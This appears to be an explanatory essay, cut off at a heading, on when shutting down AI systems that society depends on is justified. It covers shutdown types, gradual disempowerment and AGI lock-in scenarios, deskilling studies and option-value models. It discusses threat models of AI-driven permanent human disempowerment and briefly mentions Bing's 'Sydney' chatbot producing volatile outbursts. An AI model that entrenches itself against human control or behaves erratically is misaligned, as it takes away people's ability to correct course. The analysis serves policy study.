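# Shutting down AI systems that society depends on, to prevent lock-in: when it is justified and who may decide

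## Dependence on AI systems, lock-in and ways to shut down

Hospitals, banks, firms and public offices now do part of their daily work through artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some writers argue that this reliance could become irreversible, and that it might therefore be better to dismantle certain systems early, even if the losses are large. The size of those losses depends on what happens to the people who use a service once the system behind it stops.

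Suppose a city hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency, flag bleeding on brain scans and assign beds. At six in the evening, management receives an order to stop it by midnight. If the hospital still has enough radiologists on call, and nurses who have practised sorting patients by hand this year, the night will be slow and irritating. If it let those people go two years ago because the system did their work, the same order to stop the same software will leave stroke patients waiting, and some of them will die.

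AI-mediated infrastructure is a service many people rely on, such as payments, logistics, care or administration, that cannot run normally without an AI system. Both versions of the hospital are examples. Only the hospital that dismissed its staff is dependent on its AI system, meaning that stopping the system would cause serious harm because no working substitute is ready. Such a substitute is called a fallback, and it can be an older system, a weaker one, or human staff ready to take over. The hospital could end its dependence by hiring and retraining staff. Lock-in, by contrast, is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change, or can change only with losses they will not accept.

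A right to switch off an AI system is therefore less useful than it seems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, point out that an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

### Three strengths of lock-in

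Lock-in covers situations that vary greatly in how hard they are to leave. In the mildest, people could leave but would find it expensive. Economists call one cause path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make later alternatives more expensive. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a German-language paper on AI and software, draws on cloud computing research that traces such lock-in to proprietary interfaces and to data and programs that customers cannot easily move elsewhere. The paper adds a newer form, in which a firm ties its software production to particular AI models. Such a firm might need its current supplier's model to write the replacement for that supplier's product. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a physical form of lock-in, in which data centres and supply chains become costly to change once they exist.

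Money can solve all of that, at least in principle. It helps less when society as a whole can afford to leave but leaving is politically impossible, because those who would lose by it can block the decision. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes the obstruction to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology with interests in its continuance". For the hospital's system, these would include the supplier, the managers who committed their budgets to it, and quite possibly the patients. But an accident or an election can make leaving politically possible, even when the question has seemed closed for decades.

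In long-term lock-in, values, rulers or institutions become fixed for generations or indefinitely, and people who want change no longer have the means to bring it about. The extreme case is permanent human disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki describe as humanity losing its influence over the long-run course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it, perhaps while people stay alive and prosperous. One proposed route is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their work and participation. Sienicki and Sienicki set a high burden of proof for permanence. Delegating decisions to machines is not enough to establish it, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A failure to regain influence within some period of observation is not enough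 either.

The evidence for the three strengths of lock-in is very uneven. Exits that are expensive or politically blocked are familiar from older technologies. Long-term lock-in through AI is a forecast that nobody could fully confirm for generations. Calling a city's payment system "locked in" therefore tells readers little unless the writer specifies which strength they mean.

### The Collingridge dilemma

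*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) recommends evaluation before dependence on AI infrastructure becomes hard to reverse. This infrastructure may bring increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* why this advice is hard to follow. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". The hospital could easily have dropped its AI system in the first month, but it had no reason to. Five years later, the doctors may know exactly which patients the system misjudges, but the radiologists who could take over its work have left.

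Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted societies to make decisions whose mistakes are cheap to correct, rather than rely on better prediction. His measure was the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out wrong. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he favoured many small units over a few large ones, even at the loss of some economies of scale. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and he found them in cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) show at least some of these signs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* notes that they need large amounts of computing power and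 energy as well as specialised staff, and that such costs tend to concentrate the business in a few suppliers.

He also saw competition as an obstacle. Once firms or states compete to perfect a single path, they stop exploring others, and experts whose work depends on that path tend to shield it from criticism.

Collingridge's dilemma may separate the early and late stages of a technology too sharply. Some critics object that people work out what a technology is for in the middle of its development, when they have some knowledge and some control. Genus and Stirling raise a problem that matters more for shutdowns. Collingridge wanted affected people to have a say, but he never explained how to determine who they are or how to give them real influence. His argument supports keeping the ability to stop AI systems while that is still easy. It does not justify stopping them early, because a society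 that stopped every technology whose effects it could not yet foresee would also lose the harmless ones.

### How far dependence has gone

ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a company briefing on 2 December 2026 reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 collected the company's earlier disclosures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), starting with 100 million in November 2023. These are OpenAI's own counts, and neither article mentions an outside audit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people use the product more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

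The US Census Bureau surveys American firms about their use of AI every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to the copy of the data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. An executive order then led the Bureau to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in its question with "super intelligence", as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the survey that ended on 1 November, which used the new wording, the share was 25.0%. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with these, because the Bureau had until then asked only about AI in producing goods or services. Use is much higher among large firms. Willison calculates an average of 40.7% for those with 250 or more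 employees over the six surveys to early October.

None of this measures dependence. A business counts as a user if it used AI in any of its functions during those two weeks, so a bakery that had a chatbot polish its newsletter counts as much as a hospital that cannot sort patients without its system. Surveys that ask about depth find rather little of it:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years.

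- *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

- Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its programme for small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) gives the result: 86% used AI, and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

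A firm whose output per worker has not changed could presumably lose its AI tools without serious harm. The executives expected larger effects over the following three years, so this finding may soon be out of date.

The US Chamber of Commerce came closer to the right question. Among small businesses using AI, 78% said that limiting their access would slow growth and 75% that it would hurt their bottom line, according to the summary in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Slower growth is still a long way from serious harm, and the Chamber is a business lobby with a stake in the answer. (A lobby that publishes such numbers is itself an early sign of the constituency that makes leaving politically hard.)

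Average adoption figures can also miss critical dependencies. If the quarter of firms using AI includes the main payment processors, everyone else depends on AI too. Many services may rely on the same few models, so that a single shutdown would disrupt them all. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that he expects this of smaller companies in particular. The same article cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) in real time. Both companies work in security and stand to gain from alarm about these risks. Still, an organisation that has never rehearsed a shutdown does not know how dependent it is. Taken together, all these figures most likely mean that AI use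 is broad and dependence mostly shallow, with deep dependence at some critical points that nobody has mapped.

### Four kinds of shutdown

A shutdown is any deliberate stop of a running system, whether temporary or permanent. A kill switch is a technical means or legal power to stop a system quickly. The midnight order to the hospital could mean four different things.

One option is to order a pause, in which the hospital stops the system but keeps the software and data intact and intends to restart. A pause is easy to reverse, but the harm it causes may not be, since patients could die while the system is off. The danger is greatest where people depend most on the system. A pause makes sense when someone can check the suspected problem within hours or days.

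Switching to a fallback keeps the service running in a weaker form. The hospital loses speed and accuracy, and it has already paid, perhaps for years, for staff and equipment it seldom needed, but it can switch back at any time. The fallback has to be independent of whatever went wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra copies of a hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt. A backup that calls the same model through a different supplier protects the hospital if one supplier goes bankrupt, but not if the model is faulty.

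In a phase-out, the hospital shuts the system down in steps by an announced date. This gives it time to rebuild a substitute, so it depends less on the system before the last step. After that step, it loses the system's benefits and much of what it invested. The danger that prompted the order continues throughout the transition. The phase-out is easy to reverse at first but becomes harder to reverse with each step, as contracts lapse and specialists leave. Announcing the date also gives opponents time to overturn the decision.

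In a permanent dismantling, the most drastic option, the operator deletes the model, sells or scraps the machines and disbands the team. Society loses everything the system would have done later, and also the chance to discover that the fear behind the shutdown was mistaken. The only way to reverse this is to build the system again, which may be prohibitively expensive. But people will still know how to build such systems, so the dismantling lasts only as long as someone enforces it. A pause or a fallback can give society more time to act against long-term lock-in, but unlike a completed phase-out or a dismantling, both leave the system in place, so society can become dependent on it again.

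Any of the four may stop less than intended. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, because other copies may keep running and people may already have acted on the system's output. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

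### Whether to stop, and who may order it

Anyone who proposes shutting down AI-dependent infrastructure to prevent lock-in has two questions to answer. The first is whether the shutdown is justified, since it would cause fairly certain harm now to avoid a permanent loss that is only possible later. The second is who may order it on behalf of everyone who will bear the consequences. The questions need separate answers because a company might be right about the danger but have no authority to cut off millions of people who never agreed to it, while a parliament with full authority might decide foolishly. The second question concerns legitimacy, which gives the people who bear a decision reason to accept it even if they disagree. It is most pressing when one person, company or state acts unilaterally, imposing results on others without their agreement.

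Real shutdowns offer evidence on both questions, but none of the following was meant to prevent long-term lock-in. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o for commercial reasons. A US order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline on security grounds, and the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude on the same grounds. Germany gave up nuclear power for safety reasons, and governments that cut off the internet usually cite security. These cases can show what harm a sudden stop does, whether a deadline is kept and what courts demand of those who give the order, but not whether a shutdown can avert a permanent loss.

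## The argument that dependence on AI can become permanent

A hospital that has replaced its radiologists with AI can recruit and train new ones, even if that takes years. Anyone who wants to dismantle useful AI systems early therefore has to show that whole societies could lose the ability to reverse their dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and there was no machine rebellion or sudden leap in capability.

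### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without having to intend it. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

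In the United States, consumer spending accounts for around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a living too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and displaced workers moved to other work. AI might do that other work too. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and producers would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

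Firms would delegate more to AI because competitors that did so could undercut them. Software is cheap to copy, runs all night, and incurs no payroll tax. Kulveit and colleagues add a slower mechanism called anticipatory disinvestment. Once students and employers expect machines to take over a task, they stop paying to learn or teach it, so the human alternative decays before the machine is ready. In the hospital's case, young doctors would stop choosing radiology.

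Their account of culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their community. That set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. The limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which show the same behaviour with a little prompting. They concede that the harm was small.

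The argument about the state concerns revenue, force and law. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. Rulers also know that soldiers and police can refuse an order, and that officials apply rules with some discretion. AI could supply the revenue, do much of the work of the security forces, and draft and interpret the law, which would weaken each of these reasons for restraint.

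The nearest thing to evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil rents rather than taxes and tend to answer less to their people. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the units of text that AI models process, draws the same comparison and urges legislators to act while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens. Its claim that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia, where many live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers. The Saudi case is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle even to obtain land, energy and food, because AI-run activities would outbid them.

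Kulveit and colleagues argue that if wages collapse, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only shift the burden to the government. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work, so they would lose leverage over the state as it gained leverage over them. A tax on AI use has the same weakness, because it protects people's income by making the treasury dependent on AI. AI companies could also use their money to shape laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Losing influence over one institution therefore makes it harder to regain influence over the others, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

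Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in an argument like this needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not support the next. Much scholarship supports the historical step, that rulers made concessions to people whose work, taxes and military service they needed. The replacement of most human labour is a forecast, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen little sign of it. The claim that people would lose political influence once the economy no longer needed them rests largely on evidence from the oil states.

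### What could make the loss last

Regimes that stopped serving their people have often eventually fallen. Such a regime could become permanent only if something removed the usual causes of collapse, and *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do this. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that an institution built on AGI could pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper argues only that this is feasible and says little about how likely it is.

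Such an institution would first have to preserve its founders' intentions. Written documents are a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An AI system that had learned the founders' values in detail could answer such questions, and its operators could store it without loss. If they keep several copies of the data and take the majority reading, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. A similar method can protect calculations. Holding the error rate constant over *w* operations requires total work that grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*, which remains manageable even when *w* is huge.

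The institution would then need staff who carry out those intentions. People have ambitions of their own, and AI systems might too. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably with a chosen goal, and that a system's goals could drift as it learns. To limit drift, they suggest that before a major decision the institution could ask a fresh copy of the original system for its judgement, or ask many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. It could also keep its systems away from arguments that might change their goals or, at the extreme, halt philosophical and technological progress altogether. Its founders would have an easier task than today's AI companies, because human-level systems would suffice and, without competitors, the institution could use slow, expensive safety methods.

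Finally, the institution would have to survive. If it kept copies of everything across the Earth, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. If it also had unchallenged economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent such an attack. The table lists the main past causes of political change and the reasons they might stop working.

| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might stop working |
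|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | Under a world government there would be no outside powers |
| Ageing and death of rulers | New leaders brought ideological change to the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and stored copies survive accidents and assassinations |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A coalition that already dominates would keep its lead whatever anyone invents |
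| Rebellion | Coups succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside | Loyal automated forces would do neither |

Rulers' mortality may do less to prevent lock-in than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. If so, giving a regime an army that cannot mutiny would entrench it more than making its ruler immortal.

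They think the arguments about storage and survival are solid, and the one about faithful execution is somewhat less certain. They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. They see at least a 20% chance that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and think it more likely than not if alien civilisations do not interfere.

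This does not quite fit the scenario it is supposed to complete. Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that nobody directs, caused by competition between firms and between states. The lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has already ended competition, and in their main case it exists because a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. A world of rival states running on AI would still have wars, inventions and changes of government, so its rulers and values would not stay fixed. But people might never regain their part in making those changes.

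Dependence leads to lock-in only if somebody exploits the weakness it creates and then makes the result permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group might at first secure only a few decades of stability and extend it later, with no sharp moment at which the world becomes locked in. Rulers might want this just to survive a period of very fast change. All of this is conjecture, and lock-in need not be sinister. They define it as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how some important feature of the long-term future will turn out, so a society that had thought hard about its values and was happy with them could count as locked in, even though nobody in it was trapped. They also point out that some stability might be welcome, for instance if it protected human rights or democratic voting.

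### What governments could still undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers the nearer-term question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to. His test case is a proposed international agreement to cap the training of large models, and he lists 15 developments that could defeat it. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to allow inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and the spread of untracked AI chips. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models.

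Dependence consists of contracts, habits and missing staff, which people can replace if they are willing to pay and wait, but they cannot take back knowledge or copied software. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, and estimates of the saving range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If this goes far enough, a single consumer graphics chip might train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every such chip. They also could not find every copy of a model that has escaped or that its developer has published. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and the files of the largest open models come to about one terabyte. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival state.

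Waiting makes a loss that is difficult to reverse even harder to reverse, and if the loss is almost impossible to reverse, waiting can take the choice away altogether. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI will become therefore has more reason to act quickly on the training and release of new models than on the system its hospitals already use. Barnett would let existing systems keep running, partly because this makes restraint cheaper and more popular. For now, he wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor data centres and start talking to their rivals, rather than call a halt.

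Dependence can still impose a deadline indirectly. The more an economy, an army and daily life rely on AI, the more people notice what they would lose through restraint, while the danger it would avert stays abstract. Investors who paid for data centres expecting continued progress would also lose money. In Barnett's scheme, dependence and company influence also increase each other's effects. A society might need ten years to stop relying on AI services but have only two in which to stop a dangerous model. Dependence that was reversible in principle would then have done permanent damage by keeping voters from acting in time.

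These ratings are one researcher's judgement and are not based on measurements. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and he concludes that governments should act early. That makes sense for precautions that cause little disruption, such as a register of chips, but it is a poor guide to more disruptive ones, because the same reasoning would justify closing a working hospital system in any year.

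### Measured loss of skill

If dependence erodes the ability to manage without AI, some of that erosion should already be measurable. The best-known attempt to measure it concerns colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, sets out the design. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres had carried out without AI, 795 of them in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. That share fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop of 6.0 percentage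 points runs from 1.6 to 10.5. (*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the later figure as 22.1%, but 145 detections in 648 examinations come to 22.4%.)

If the software caused a fall of that size, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would probably have found before. The software may not be the cause, because nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the two periods may have differed in season or in the mix of patients. The reviewers searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this one study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes evidence on the long-term effects as scarce, and notes that recent studies in everyday practice have cast doubt on whether the software improves detection.

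Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report the opposite effect for beginners, with trainees who had learned with AI doing better in their later colonoscopies. That result is even less reliable because the study included only six endoscopists. Both findings could be true, since software that points out growths might teach novices what to look for but make experts less attentive.

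*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways AI can harm clinicians' skills. Practised clinicians may lose an ability (deskilling), clinicians may absorb the system's errors (mis-skilling), and beginners may never acquire the ability at all (never-skilling). An endoscopist whose skills have declined can presumably recover them with practice. Never-skilling is more likely to make dependence permanent, because once a profession's last trained members retire, nobody is left to teach the skill, and the profession would have to rebuild it from books and recordings.

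Managers may not notice this happening. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that plausible AI output leads them to believe they have replaced the underlying skill, so they hire fewer juniors, and the gap becomes apparent only when something unfamiliar breaks. The paper synthesises existing research and presents no new data. It cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools on their own large projects but believed the tools had sped them up. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown finding is probably out of date. The misjudgement is more worrying, because it suggests that users are poor judges of how a tool affects their work.

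None of this evidence covers a whole society. Two three-month periods cannot show whether the Polish doctors would regain their skill once the software was gone. A country would lose the skill for good only if it could no longer draw on other hospitals, retired specialists or foreign specialists. Nor could a clinical study show whether citizens would keep their influence over a government, because that influence is not a skill like spotting polyps.

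### Why would nobody correct course?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the gradual scenarios hard to believe because the people in them resist so little. He observes that the feedback loops of Kulveit and colleagues only make matters worse, as if nobody would organise against a change that was ruining them. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the European Union, the United States and China would all end up in the same "global and permanent" condition, because the EU regulates AI more strictly than the US and protects workers more, while China's Communist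 Party tightly controls how AI is deployed there.

Jedlička adds that forecasts can affect whether they come true. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Widespread fear of disempowerment might instead prevent it, by producing a movement that stops it. He calls this a social singularity, a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity.

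Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that pressure to automate would affect every institution through which people might do so, and that AI would help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks this dismisses conflict too quickly, but his own examples are inconclusive, since he admits that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. He also concedes that the decline might continue for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, even permanently. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc in its defence. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it weakens the case for permanent loss less, because conflict can cause lock-in as well as prevent it.

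Firms are the least likely to correct dependence on AI, because one that pays for fallback staff has to charge more than a rival that doesn't. A costly outage may lead some firms to restore fallbacks, since they bear the loss themselves. But the public's declining influence costs no company money. A rule that binds all competitors equally, such as a minimum number of trained staff per hospital, would solve this, and only governments can impose it.

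Voters, including people who have lost their jobs, can demand such a rule. Norway was a democracy well before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it, so it fits the comparison with oil states poorly. Perhaps the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter more than where the money comes from. The greater difficulty is that relative disempowerment would feel like success, with growing wealth, better public services and less crime. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would make the loss visible, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Voters may still react late, as they did with fossil fuels, but they could still correct some of the loss.

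Courts can restrain a government against its will, but they generally need a plaintiff with a definite injury and a law that somebody has broken. They can hear a claim from a woman whom an algorithm wrongly denies a benefit, but not from a population whose labour the state no longer needs. Judges can probably do no more than protect the ways others can correct course, including elections, appeals and the right to have a human official decide.

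Rivalry between states best explains why even a well-governed country might let itself become dependent on AI, since holding back could leave it behind its enemies. This explanation is convincing for armies but much less so for hospitals and benefits offices, because slowness there does not expose a country to attack.

The weakest step, then, is from correction becoming harder to correction becoming impossible. Voters and courts would have to fail in every major state and keep failing. That is easiest to imagine where governments automate force, because a ruler who no longer needs people to police the streets or fight can ignore a lost election or a court order. A system that sorts emergency patients gives nobody that power, even if the hospital depends on it heavily. The argument from permanence therefore supports early, disruptive dismantling much better for automated police and armies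 than for most of the services that people rely on every day. Applying it to those services requires Barnett's indirect argument, that relying on them would stop voters from acting against something worse.

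## Weighing a certain disruption against a possible permanent loss

A shutdown causes immediate losses, while the lock-in it would prevent may never happen. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a similar choice. They asked whether an authority should preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, when it cannot yet tell which will prove more valuable. Because the authority can log a preserved forest later but cannot bring back a felled one, it should count the loss of future choice against logging, even if logging looks slightly better today.

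### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. (It is also called quasi-option value, including in the OECD's text on cost-benefit analysis.) In an invented example, logging a forest next year is equally likely to be worth 40 more than preserving it or 20 less. The average gain is 10, so a planner who considers only the average will log now for any profit this year. A planner who waits to learn which case holds will log only in the good one, and an even chance of gaining 40 is worth 20. The option value is the difference of 10, and logging this year makes sense only if this year's profit exceeds it.

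Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain future benefits of the two choices and E means the average over what might happen, then

option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always stick with the original choice. It arises even when planners are indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests: planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

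The rule is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, such as felling a forest or leaving it alone. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. This may well apply to hospitals, which cannot make up for a month of missed strokes with better care next year.

### Losses on both sides

Waiting to cut down a forest keeps every choice open. But if an AI system already runs a service, people go on using it while we wait, and they may come to depend on it more. Early restraint would then be the equivalent of leaving the trees standing.

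But a shutdown can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients while a system is off. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts that regulators should pay something to keep their options open, but objects that irreversibility "might well lie on all sides". In his example from climate policy, burning less coal may mean relying more on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. He also points out that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, since the time spent on it can't be recovered. Calling a loss irreversible therefore gives little guidance unless we also know how large it is.

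Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighs sunk costs against sunk benefits. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But the smoke may do damage that nobody can repair later, which is a reason to act now. In the simplest version of his model, uncertainty about future harm raises the level of harm that justifies acting by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how harm grows and fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year (figures chosen here for illustration), γ is 2, so the harm has to reach twice the level at which acting would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. At a volatility of 40%, it has to reach nearly four times that level.

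The apparently strong case for leaving AI systems alone assumes that shutting them down would do the same harm however long society waits, and that society will always be able to do it. People who fear lock-in deny this, so a fair comparison has to include the chance of losing that ability.

### A two-period model

Suppose a government can dismantle an AI system now, or decide in five years' time, when it will know whether the system is harmful. Five quantities matter:

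- C0 is the cost of dismantling now, including the benefits that people forgo.
- C1 is the cost of dismantling later, including any harm the system does in the meantime.
- q is the chance that the system proves harmful.
- p is the chance that society is locked in by then.
- L is the loss if the system is harmful and society is locked in.

If the system proves harmless, the government keeps it and loses nothing by having waited. If it proves harmful, the government can still dismantle it with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C1, and otherwise society suffers L. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the expected cost of waiting, and dismantling now is cheaper if

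C0 < q[(1 − p)C1 + pL].

In an invented example, C0 is 100, C1 is 150, L is 10,000 and q is 5%. If p is 10%, the expected harm from waiting is 0.05 × (0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 10,000) = 56.75, so the government should wait, even though the possible damage (L) is a hundred times the harm from dismantling the system today (C0). If p is 30%, the expected harm from waiting is 155.25, so the government should dismantle it. The two choices have equal expected harm when p is about 18.8%.

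Waiting wins at 10% only because the government learns something. If five years of use revealed nothing, it would have to dismantle blindly in the second period, with an expected loss of 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 185, compared with 100 for dismantling at once. The prospect of learning is worth 43.25, the difference between 100 and 56.75. Fisher makes the general point that being able to postpone a decision has no value to someone who learns nothing by waiting. This weakens the case for waiting when lock-in is gradual, because people may notice that they have lost influence only once they can no longer get it back. A hospital will learn from a five-year trial whether its software misses strokes, but a country will learn much less from one about whether its voters still have influence.

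The numbers also assume that stopping later costs more than stopping now. One reason is loss of skill, which Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put into an equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

H is human skill and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term represents learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves and is faster if they already have some skill. The second represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. Once skill is close to zero, switching off the AI hardly helps, because learning from scratch is very slow. In the simulations, skill collapses abruptly when AI reaches roughly 85% of full capability on the model's scale.

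There is good reason to distrust the threshold. Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from a single before-and-after comparison in each of four fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, which could not show that the software caused the decline. Whether the collapse is nearly permanent also depends heavily on ε, the ability to relearn from nothing. They set ε at 0.01, but it would presumably be higher in a country that can hire foreign teachers. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Still, one useful result is that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the simulation's baseline. For the hospital, that would mean radiologists reading one scan in five unaided.

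### Paying for a fallback

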